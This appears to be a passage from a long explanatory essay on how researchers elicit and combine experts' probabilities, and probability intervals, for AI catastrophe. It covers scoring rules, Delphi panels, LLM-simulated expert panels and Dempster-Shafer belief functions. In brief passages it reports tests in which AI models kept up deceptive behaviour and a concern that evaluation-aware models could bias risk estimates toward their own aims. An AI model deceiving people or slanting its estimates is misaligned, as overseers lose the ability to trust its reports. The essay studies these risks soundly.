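The other reply is that forecasters with excellent records are unlikely to share a large bias. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, two of whom helped invent reciprocal scoring, explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that the organisers expected to have a probability between 10% and 90%, and that nobody has tested whether the same selection and training produce teams that can forecast very rare events well. Our expert's lower probability of 2% is outside the tested range, and most of the sceptics' forecasts of an AI catastrophe are much further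 outside it.

The choice of reference panel can also determine the answer. Suppose a researcher had used reciprocal scoring with participants in the adversarial collaboration. A concerned participant who believed 20% would have scored best by answering about 0.12% if the panel was the sceptics, and 20% if it was her own group. Mixing the groups would not help much, because the median of six sceptics and five concerned participants would be a sceptic's forecast, and replacing one sceptic with a concerned participant would make it a concerned participant's.

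### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) does not reward people for agreeing with a majority. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions. The first part of her score is

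ln(actual share choosing her answer / average predicted share),

where the average is geometric.

Suppose a researcher asks many experts whether the chance of an AI disaster before 2100 is above 5%. They all start out thinking that either 60% or 20% of the group will say "yes", with equal probability. An expert who would say "yes" treats her own view as evidence that the view is common, so she now gives the 60% figure a three-in-four chance and expects 50% of the others to agree with her. An expert who would say "no" expects only 33% to say "yes". The average prediction will lie between 33% and 50%, so the first expert expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. She therefore expects a score of about 0.11 if she says "yes" and −0.19 if she says "no". The second expert expects a higher score for saying "no", so both have a reason to be honest as long as they expect the others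 to be honest.

The researcher doesn't need to know these starting beliefs, but the experts have to share them. *Collective Revelation* describes the usual assumption that each person's view is an independent random draw from a distribution everyone knows. The method also works best with a large group, because one person's answer then hardly changes the shares.

The AI debate fits these assumptions badly. People who have read published surveys may already know how opinion is divided. If everyone correctly predicts the share of experts who will give each answer, each actual share divided by its predicted share is 1. Every answer then scores ln(1) = 0, so the score gives experts no reason to answer truthfully. AI researchers' views are also not independent, because colleagues influence each other and many rely on the same few arguments.

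The method has some experimental support on simpler questions. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items did not exist. People who claimed to know the invented items lost many points, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. But people could easily tell whether they recognised a name. An honest answer about AI risk requires much more thought and may still be inaccurate.

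A later version, described in Robin Hanson's blog post *Surprising Popularity*, uses the same information to look for the correct answer. It treats an answer as more likely to be true if more people choose it than the group expected. This could identify the correct answer even when only a minority knows it, because people who know an unfamiliar fact often realise that others don't. In the AI debate, however, both sides think the other has missed something, and both know that they disagree.

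### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market normally pays people once the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying them according to the market's last forecast instead. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast the market has a fixed chance of closing, such as 5%, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The final few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money for bringing the forecast closer to the final one.

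If the final forecast is r, the previous person's forecast was q₀ and our forecaster's is q₁, her payment is proportional to

r × ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose an expert raises the forecast of a disaster from 5% to 10%. If the final forecast is 12%, she earns about 0.036. If the final forecast is 5%, she loses about 0.017. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a market in which everybody copies the first person pays almost nobody.

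A forecaster earns the most, on average, by reporting what she expects the final forecast to be. The last person to forecast will know everything the market has revealed by then, plus some evidence of their own. If the two interpret evidence in the same way, the forecaster can't predict whether that extra evidence will raise or lower the forecast, so the final forecast she expects is her own probability. The main complication is that she may be tempted to mislead the last person by exaggerating. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this temptation disappears if enough people with independent evidence forecast after her, which is why the final few don't receive a score.

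For this to work, everyone must be a rational, risk-neutral Bayesian and know that the others are too. They must share a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before anyone receives private evidence. Each piece of evidence must lead to a different forecast, so that others can work out what a forecaster has seen. Finally, people's evidence must be independent given the true outcome, meaning that someone who knew the outcome could learn nothing more about one person's evidence from another's. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that guarantees for ordinary prediction markets rely on the same independence.

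A common prior is the least plausible assumption for AI risk. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with a common prior cannot knowingly continue to disagree about a probability. The adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of discussion, which is hard to explain if the participants started from the same prior. Without a common prior, a concerned forecaster who expected a sceptic to close the market would report a number close to the sceptic's. The theory also doesn't cover our expert, because a person with an interval has no single prior to share.

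Srinivasan and colleagues prove their results mathematically and do not test the market on people. They say that few experiments have tested related mechanisms and that the results were mixed.

### Could any of this reveal an interval?

Reciprocal scoring is the simplest method to extend to intervals. The researcher could ask everyone on one team to predict the other team's median lower and upper probabilities, and pay for accuracy on each. No scoring rule can do this for the chance of a disaster itself, but the two medians are ordinary numbers that the researcher will know the same day. The researcher can also choose a scale that suits small probabilities. If the payment depends on the difference between the logarithms of the prediction and the median, predicting 1% when the median is 0.1% reduces the payment as much as predicting 10% when the median is 1%.

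The answers would measure what experts expect others on the panel to say. If our expert's own interval is 2% to 20% but she expects the other team's median bounds to be 1% and 8%, she earns most by reporting "1% to 8%". If she expects their bounds to match hers, she reports 2% to 20%, and the researcher cannot tell whether that is her own view or her prediction of theirs. The rule also gives nobody a reason to report an honest width. If each team expects the other to answer "0% to 100%", everyone does best by giving that answer too, and the same is true of a falsely precise "5% to 5%".

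Settling the urn bets with a panel's forecast would have a similar effect. Suppose the researcher announces that a bet on the disaster will win tonight with a chance equal to the other team's median forecast. Our expert is sure that this median will be between 4% and 7%, but she cannot narrow it down further. For her, the bet on the disaster now has a 4% to 7% chance of winning. She matches it with an urn containing at least 4 red and 93 blue balls, so the researcher measures an interval of 4% to 7%, even though her interval for the disaster is 2% to 20%.

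The truth serum could use intervals as its multiple-choice answers, but it would then need many people. Dividing the probability scale into ten bands would give 55 possible pairs of a lower and an upper band. In a panel of 12 experts, most pairs would get no votes, and one person's choice could make an answer look surprisingly common.

None of these studies asked people for a probability interval for a single event, so the extensions are untested. A first experiment could use events that will resolve within a few months. One random group would bet on the events using partly known urns, while another would predict the median bounds of a separate panel. If the second group's intervals were much narrower, rewarding people for predicting a panel would probably hide uncertainty about AI disasters too. The researcher could also ask the second group for their own intervals, without payment. Experts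 whose own intervals differed greatly from their predictions would be those who thought the panel was wrong, though they would have no financial incentive to state their own intervals carefully.

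## What happens when experts are simply asked for bounds?

A researcher who cannot pay experts for accuracy can still ask each of them for a lower and an upper probability. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 climate scientists about major changes that may take centuries to unfold in five parts of the climate system: the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the El Niño cycle. The scientists gave intervals for the chance of each change under a given amount of warming, so they did not also have to predict the warming.

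The intervals were wide, but their lower bounds were still informative. Kriegler and colleagues calculated that the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes was at least 16% if the world warmed by 2 to 4°C from its 2000 level, and at least 56% if it warmed by more than 4°C. A government that would act on a 16% risk could decide to act without a best guess of the probability.

Kriegler and colleagues designed their questions to collect intervals, so their study provides little evidence of how many people have a range in mind when a survey asks for one number. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) tested this in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, using the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. They asked people without dementia for the percentage chance that they would develop it and the chance that they would need long-term care. They then asked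 whether each answer was exact, and people who had rounded or approximated could give a more exact number or a range.

Nearly half the respondents had a range in mind. Almost a third of those with a single number had rounded it. First answers also tended to be higher for small probabilities, and lower for large ones, than the answers people gave after the follow-up question. If AI experts do the same, a survey that stops at the first answer will exaggerate small risks.

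People were much less likely to give a range or round their answer when they estimated their need for care assuming they knew whether they would have dementia. Much of their uncertainty about care therefore came from uncertainty about dementia. A researcher could divide an AI question the same way. Our expert gives a disaster before 2100 a 2% to 20% chance, but she might give a much narrower interval if she could assume that developers will notice dangerous behaviour early.

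These respondents were members of the public judging their own health, and people may answer carelessly when they have nothing to gain from accuracy. In the chip experiment, evidence narrowed stated intervals much less than it narrowed intervals from bets. A structured protocol is meant to get more careful answers from experts without paying them for accuracy.

### The IDEA protocol

The best-known protocol of this kind for ranges is IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others. Delphi studies are slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites an estimate of three to four months for a three-round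 study.

Under IDEA, each expert first investigates the question and answers alone. The group then discusses the anonymous answers, so the experts can share evidence and discover where they have read the question differently. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the researcher combines these estimates with a formula.

Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, recommend four questions about an unknown quantity:

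1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The order matters because people who start with a best guess tend to choose bounds too close to it, a bias called anchoring. The fourth question deals with overconfidence. Many researchers ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and people usually give ranges that are too narrow. Under IDEA, the expert instead chooses a range first and then judges how likely it is to contain the truth.

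In *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the four questions in three studies, in which 79 specialists predicted disease rates or the sizes of marine animal populations. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time contained it about 68% of the time, which was better than in earlier research but still overconfident. Two of the studies compared the four questions with the usual three. The four did better, but the samples were so small that the true benefit could have been anywhere from negligible to large.

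Experts choose different levels of confidence, so the researcher has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 7% of cyberattacks of a certain kind will succeed, and the expert is 60% confident that the figure is between 2% and 20%. To turn this into a 90% range, the researcher multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/60, or 1.5. The upper bound becomes 26.5%. The lower bound becomes −0.5%, which the researcher has to replace with zero, so rescaling can erase a low bound that the expert chose carefully.

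The result is a credible interval for the success rate, not a probability interval like our expert's "2% to 20%". She cannot say how confident she is in her range because she has no weights to give the members of her inner committee. In their guide, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question for single events and ask only for the lowest, highest and best values.

Even then, "lowest plausible" might not mean "lower probability" to her. She might leave out the most extreme members of her committee as implausible and answer "5% to 17%", or she might widen her range to include what respected colleagues believe. A researcher could reduce this ambiguity by defining each bound with an imagined bet. For example, the lower bound could be the largest share of red balls at which she would still be sure that betting on the disaster was at least as good as betting on red.

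### Nine experts on AI-assisted ransomware

The most detailed use of IDEA for AI risk is about cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack and uses a human panel for one. In that attack, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in a web application, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.

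Of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached, nine agreed to take part. Each received estimates for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, then estimated how those figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test task. The tasks came from the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Some questions were about the chance that attackers would succeed at one step of the attack, given success at the previous step. Others were about how many groups would attempt such attacks, how often they would try and how much damage each success would do.

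Every expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five tasks under each of ten factors. Each estimate needed a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a level of confidence, so each expert had to give 200 numbers in each of two rounds. The experts also wrote down their reasons. Between rounds, they met online to discuss their answers, with superforecasters leading.

Individual experts therefore did give bounds, but on rates and quantities rather than on the probability of a single event. The companion paper on the method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), justifies asking for a range and a best guess by citing the high uncertainty about where AI is heading. The researchers then turned each answer into a single probability distribution. If an expert is 80% confident that a success rate is between 2% and 20%, with a best guess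 of 7%, one distribution that fits has a mean of 12%. If she is 93% confident in the same range, with the same best guess, one that fits has a mean of about 10%. The model uses this mean to calculate the expected number of successful attacks, and so attributes to the expert a precise belief well above her best guess.

To judge the widths, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. They reasoned that someone who knows the answer should be sure of it and close to the others, and that someone further away should be less sure. The rank correlation between width and distance averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

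A high correlation does not show that an expert's ranges are wide enough. If she cut every range to a tenth of its width, her score would stay the same because the order of the widths would not change. A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because an expert who disagrees with the group may have better evidence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the truth.

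Two answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline figure for attackers without AI, and seems to have ignored that baseline. Taken literally, the answer means that AI would make attackers much worse off. That is possible, since an unreliable tool can waste an attacker's time, but a slip is more likely. Another expert gave identical answers for all five tasks on one factor, as if the AI's capability made no difference. The expert may have sincerely believed that AI skill barely affects that factor, or may have been tired after dozens of similar questions. A researcher who compared each answer with the baseline during the session could have asked both experts what they meant.

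The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the test tasks got harder. This did not happen with probabilities, possibly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, which left the experts less room to differ. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions.

### Panels simulated by language models

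Nine models required thousands of estimates, which would have been too many for human experts, so Murray and colleagues did the rest of the work by asking the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary specialists. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. It also sometimes estimated that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although it had been told that this system could solve all the easier tasks as well.

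Lorenz and Fritz developed the idea into a full Delphi study, with language models as both the experts and the mediator. Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study, one of the human studies they used for comparison. They first tested the panels on questions with known answers. In each test, a panel saw the success rates of various AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and had to predict the rate of another agent. The table gives the results for panels that used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

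| Benchmark | Correlation with true rates | Average error of the panels | Error from guessing the mean of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 points | 16.7 points |

These are good predictions, but the panels made them by knowing how similar systems had performed on the same test. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the average correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and became negative on the other two. A panel judging the chance of a disaster before 2100 has no comparable results to use.

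The panels' ranges were much worse than their best guesses. The range between the lowest and highest plausible values contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. Disagreement within a panel is not a good substitute, because five personas on one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model gave first answers 2.4 percentage points apart, and only 0.5 points apart after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models gave answers 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 points apart afterwards.

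For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study of how much AI would help people develop malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of the first panel, and Claude Opus 4.1 within 12.8. But the second human panel gave consistently lower estimates, so GPT-5.1 agreed closely with one group of experts whose answers another group did not share, and nobody knows which group was right.

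They also used simulated panels to repeat a 2019 study in which glaciologists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 with high warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both models gave about 65. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The simulated panels stayed closest to the humans near known baselines and diverged on distant or extreme cases, which matter most for AI disasters.

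Even there, agreement between language models and human experts would be weak evidence, because the models learn from the papers, reports and forecasts that experts write and read. Both can therefore repeat the same mistake, as two teams can under reciprocal scoring. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can give final proof for quantities nobody can observe.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise further concerns about simulated panels in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop of 22 experts. One is circularity, because the systems estimating the danger are built in the same way as those being assessed. As models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates could be biased in ways that suit their own aims. Someone could also manipulate the training data, which shape the answers. Policymakers may distrust a simulated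 panel even if it is accurate. Jackson and colleagues do not reject such panels, since few people know both AI and a field such as biosecurity, but they want human oversight and much more validation. Malcolm Murray, who led the ransomware study, co-wrote the report, so these criticisms come partly from a developer of the method.

Simulated panels may be most useful for finding badly worded questions. The ransomware study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 when one does. When Lorenz and Fritz asked about the ransom, four of the five specialists on each simulated panel started from the product, $165,000, instead of the amount paid. The specialists' written reasoning showed the misunderstanding, and a clearer question brought GPT-5.1 within 6% of the human median. A researcher could find such problems in an afternoon, before taking up human experts' time.

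### A survey of 272 experts on 24 risks

The largest recent Delphi study of AI risk did not ask for bounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 people completed. Participants rated only the risks they had expertise in, so each of the 24 risks had 34 to 163 raters.

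MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has published the wording of the main question. It asked how likely each of five levels of harm was to result from a given risk between 2025 and 2030, assuming that nobody took additional measures against AI risks. Each expert divided 100 points among the levels:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Less than $10,000 |
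| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

The full scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and loss of privacy, and the researchers told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. A financial loss of $50 billion did not fall into any level, because the researchers had raised the lower limit for catastrophic losses after a pilot test.

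The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That average fell to 12% when the experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, affordable precautions.

Dividing 100 points among levels of harm lets an expert express uncertainty about how bad the harm will be, but she has to give each level an exact probability. Someone who had a range in mind for the probability of a catastrophe would have had to pick one number from it, such as the midpoint or the upper end.

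The study reports ranges, such as 16.9% to 26.4% around the average of 21.5%. These are 95% confidence intervals for the average, calculated by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how unsure each expert was. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that experts disagreed most about how many points to assign to catastrophe.

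### Response scales and very small risks

The format may also have raised the estimates of catastrophe. An expert with no idea how bad the harm will be might spread the 100 points evenly across the five levels, which puts 20 on catastrophe. If the researchers had split "catastrophic" into two levels, the same expert would have put 33 points on the pair. Psychologists call this partition dependence. It cannot explain all the answers, because an even spread gives an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale, and the average for dangerous capabilities was 3.49. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give a random half of the experts a scale with different levels.

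Averages can also overstate the typical expert's estimate when most experts think a risk is small. If nine experts give catastrophe a 1% chance and a tenth gives it 50%, the average is 5.9%, about six times what most of them believe. Saeri and colleagues report that all 24 averages stayed above 5% even with precautions, but this does not show that a typical expert saw a 5% risk.

They contrast their results with forecasting tournaments, where estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the gap must come from the definitions, because the threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths in the tournament they discuss, while their own was 1 million deaths or an equivalent harm of another kind. The participants also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much the response scale contributed.

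The Forecasting Research Institute's experiments with college graduates better isolate the effect of the response format. Participants' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they saw examples of the odds of rare events. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

People typing a percentage can treat 1% as the smallest serious answer, since anything lower needs a decimal point. Examples of rare events show them how much room there is below 1%, but may also suggest that an answer of one in several million is expected, so the low answers are not necessarily the honest ones. To separate the two effects, a researcher could give some people a percentage scale with examples and others an odds scale without them, and could vary how rare the examples are.

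The same difficulty affects both ends of a stated interval. A slider that moves in whole percentage points is as coarse as the two-cursor screen. A logarithmic slider, on which equal distances multiply the probability by the same factor, has more room for small probabilities. But if it runs from one in a million to certainty, its midpoint is one in a thousand, compared with 50% on the percentage slider. Someone who tends to stay near the middle would give bounds that are too high on the percentage slider. If our expert had this tendency, the 2% and 20% bounds would both move down on the logarithmic slider.

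A researcher could ask for each bound both as a percentage and as odds, some time apart, and show the expert any difference. If the expert answers "2% to 20%" the first time and "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100" the second, the intervals do not overlap, and the researcher should report neither until the expert has explained which one she means.

### Combining three experts' intervals

Once experts have stated their intervals, a government may want one interval for the whole panel. Suppose our expert gives the disaster 2% to 20%, a second gives it 1% to 8%, and a third gives it 5% to 30%. The researcher could average the bounds, take the envelope (from the lowest bound to the highest), or take the overlap, which contains only the probabilities all three accept.

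| Method | Pooled interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the bounds | 2.7% to 19.3% | 16.7 points |
| Envelope | 1% to 30% | 29 points |
| Overlap | 5% to 8% | 3 points |

Averaging the bounds describes a typical member of the panel. The pooled width is the average of the three widths, so it does not grow when the experts disagree. If the three experts were certain that the probability was 1%, 10% and 30% respectively, the pooled answer would be 13.7% with no interval around it. Averaging does preserve the logical rules that the individual intervals satisfied, including the complement rule. Weights based on performance on test questions, as in Cooke's model, could replace the equal weights.

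Very low estimates also have little effect on an ordinary average. If the second expert changed her answer to "0.001% to 0.01%", the pooled interval would still be 2.3% to 16.7%. A geometric average, which multiplies the three experts' figures for each bound and takes the cube root, would give 0.2% to 1.8%. The choice of average then matters more than most of the experts' own uncertainty. Geometric averages also break the complement rule. With the original three intervals, the pooled lower probability of the disaster is 2.15%, so the upper probability of no disaster should be 97.85%. The geometric average of the experts' own figures for that upper probability is 97.3%.

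The envelope is the safest choice for a government that wants to include everything its experts consider possible. But a single expert can control it, and one answer of "0% to 100%" makes the whole panel look completely ignorant. The envelope is also the same for the three experts who were certain of 1%, 10% and 30% as for a panel whose members all say "1% to 30%". Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker found that people treat conflicting experts differently from experts who agree on a range, even when both give equivalent information.

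The overlap is the most dangerous of the three for risk estimates, because it can narrow as disagreement grows. Each expert's interval is at least 7 points wide, but the overlap is only 3 points wide. If the third expert raised her lower probability from 5% to 10%, there would be no overlap. Taking the overlap makes sense only if every expert's interval is sure to contain all the probabilities the evidence supports, and in that case an empty overlap proves that at least one expert is wrong.

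Overlaps for several events can also contradict one another. Suppose two experts divide the future into four periods, exactly one of which will contain some event. The first gives each of the first two periods 30% to 40%, and each of the last two 0% to 30%. The second swaps these ranges, giving 0% to 30% to the first two periods and 30% to 40% to the last two. Each expert's intervals are coherent, but the two experts overlap only at 30% for every period, which adds up to 120%.

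A researcher should therefore publish each expert's interval and use the average and the envelope only as summaries. An average of 2.7% to 19.3% and an envelope of 1% to 30% don't show that the second expert's upper probability is only 8%. Readers also need her reasons, because she may have evidence that the other two have not seen, and because methods such as Dempster's rule combine evidence rather than bounds.

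## Can judgements of the evidence for and against replace a probability?

An expert's upper and lower bounds on a probability do not show how much evidence supports them. In May 2026 Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, proposed asking about the evidence directly. Policymakers would still ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Whatever remains after the two answers counts as ignorance.

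Lohn's reason is that a single probability mixes ignorance with randomness. He cites tests in which AI models kept up deceptive behaviour about 85% of the time. That figure describes randomness in the models' behaviour, but experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond.

### Belief, Plausibility and the half-seen die

Lohn illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three could have anything on them.

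You know of only one star, so the strength of your evidence that the next roll will show a star, called your Belief, is 1/6. This doesn't make you 5/6 sure of a blank, because some of the unseen sides may have stars. Only the two sides you know are blank count against a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides have the same proportion of stars as the ones you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

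Both terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. For an AI catastrophe, Lohn writes an expert's answers as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is her certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is her certainty that it will not, and I is her ignorance. The three add up to one, and

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I.

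The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

### One probability, many triplets

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by leaving out the ignorance and dividing C by C + N. Many triplets then give the same probability, so a policymaker who heard only "25%" could not tell how much evidence the expert had. Her triplet could be [0.25, 0.75, 0], which leaves no ignorance and puts Belief and Plausibility both at 0.25. It could also be [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means that she has almost no evidence either way and puts the Plausibility of a catastrophe at 0.997.

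But the second triplet gives 25% only because the formula assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the evidence she has. That may be reasonable for a die with half its sides showing. Here, she has only four thousandths of the total evidence, so lowering N from 0.003 to 0.001 would raise her probability from 25% to 50%. If she kept the original triplet but split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, she would get 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, or about 50%.

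Lohn remarks in a footnote that ignorance works like a starting probability of 50%. Someone who really started at 50% and then learned what the triplet contains would not end at 25%, however. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, shows how to treat such evidence in the ordinary Bayesian way. For a single event, his rule multiplies the starting odds by

(1 − N) / (1 − C).

For the second triplet this ratio is 0.997/0.999, so the evidence changes almost nothing, and a person who started at 50% stays at about 50%. The table compares the three conversions.

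| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split evenly | Update from 50% | Update from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.3% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 100% | 62.5% | 57% | 1.3% |

The third triplet belongs to someone who has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. Lohn thinks people who say "25%" may sometimes mean this, using "probability" for what he calls Belief. His formula would give such a person a 100% probability of catastrophe, even if her C were only 0.001.

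The choice of formula also affects how much experts seem to disagree. Lohn considers the sceptical and concerned groups' starting medians of 0.001 and 0.25 for extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and points out that the two groups could have had the same Belief. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], in which case they would disagree only about the case against catastrophe. If the ignorance is split evenly, however, the same triplets give 25% and 50%, so a 250-fold disagreement becomes twofold.

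Lohn doesn't claim that the groups had equal Beliefs, and nobody asked the participants the question that would have settled this. The concerned participants argued that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics argued that large changes tend to be slow. He therefore expects the concerned group to have a higher C and the sceptics a higher N.

### Combining two experts

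Lohn gives an example in which expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain, figures chosen because they are easy to work with. Before combining them, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If both experts are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

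both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other parts by their sum, 0.71, so that they add up to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Yager's rule, a later alternative, moves the conflict into ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is low under both rules, but plausibility is 4.2% under Dempster's and 32% under Yager's.

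The analyst could also treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, or decide that both experts are only 30% reliable. In the second case, each expert's C and N fall to 30% of their original values and the rest becomes ignorance. The next table gives the combined Belief and Plausibility for each reading.

| What the rest means | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 4.2% to 4.2% | 3% to 32% |
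| Ignorance | 32% to 100% | 32% to 100% |
| Certainty, but each expert is 30% reliable | 7.8% to 58% | 7.6% to 59% |

The Belief depends much more on the reading than on the rule, ranging from 3% to 32% although the experts' stated figures never change. This supports Lohn's case for asking about N, since an analyst who has to guess it can get very different answers. The result also depends on the reliability figure, which the analyst supplies. If that figure were 60% instead of 30%, Dempster's rule would give 11% to 28%, halving the Plausibility.

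Dempster's rule combines two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. When there is no ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem with a starting probability of 50%, so any estimate below 50% counts as evidence against a catastrophe, and the two experts reinforce each other. If both had started at 10% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would combine them to 28%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started cannot tell whether their answers are evidence for or against a catastrophe.

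With three or more experts, the result of Yager's rule can also depend on the order in which their triplets are combined. Suppose a third expert's triplet is [0.9, 0.1, 0]. Combining A with B and then adding the third gives [0.288, 0.097, 0.615]. Combining A with the third and then adding B gives [0.183, 0.692, 0.125], so the case against catastrophe is about seven times as strong as in the first order. An analyst can avoid this by multiplying all three triplets together before moving any conflict into ignorance.

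### Experts who have read the same papers

Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent, like that of two witnesses who saw a crime from different windows. Two AI specialists who have learned from the same few arguments and test results usually provide no more evidence together than either does alone.

Treating shared evidence as independent can quickly produce false confidence. Suppose ten experts read the same report and each gives the triplet [0.05, 0.25, 0.7], which means a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 75%. Dempster's rule treats the report as ten separate reports and gives a Belief of 4.5% and a Plausibility of 9%. The combined result nearly rules out a catastrophe, even though each expert claimed to be mostly ignorant.

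For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric average of their figures for each of C, N and I, then rescales the results to add up to one. The two experts with 30% reliability have triplets of [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], which pool to [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. Each pooled figure lies between the experts' own figures or very close to them, and pooling ten identical triplets gives the same triplet back. If neither expert assigns anything to ignorance, 15% and 20% pool to about 17%, four times the figure from Dempster's rule.

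A weakness of this method is that if one expert puts C at exactly zero, the pooled C is zero, however strong the others' evidence is. An expert who enters 0 because she knows of no evidence for a catastrophe would therefore cancel any evidence the others have. Dempster's rule handles this case better, because it treats her entry as ignorance and the others' evidence still counts.

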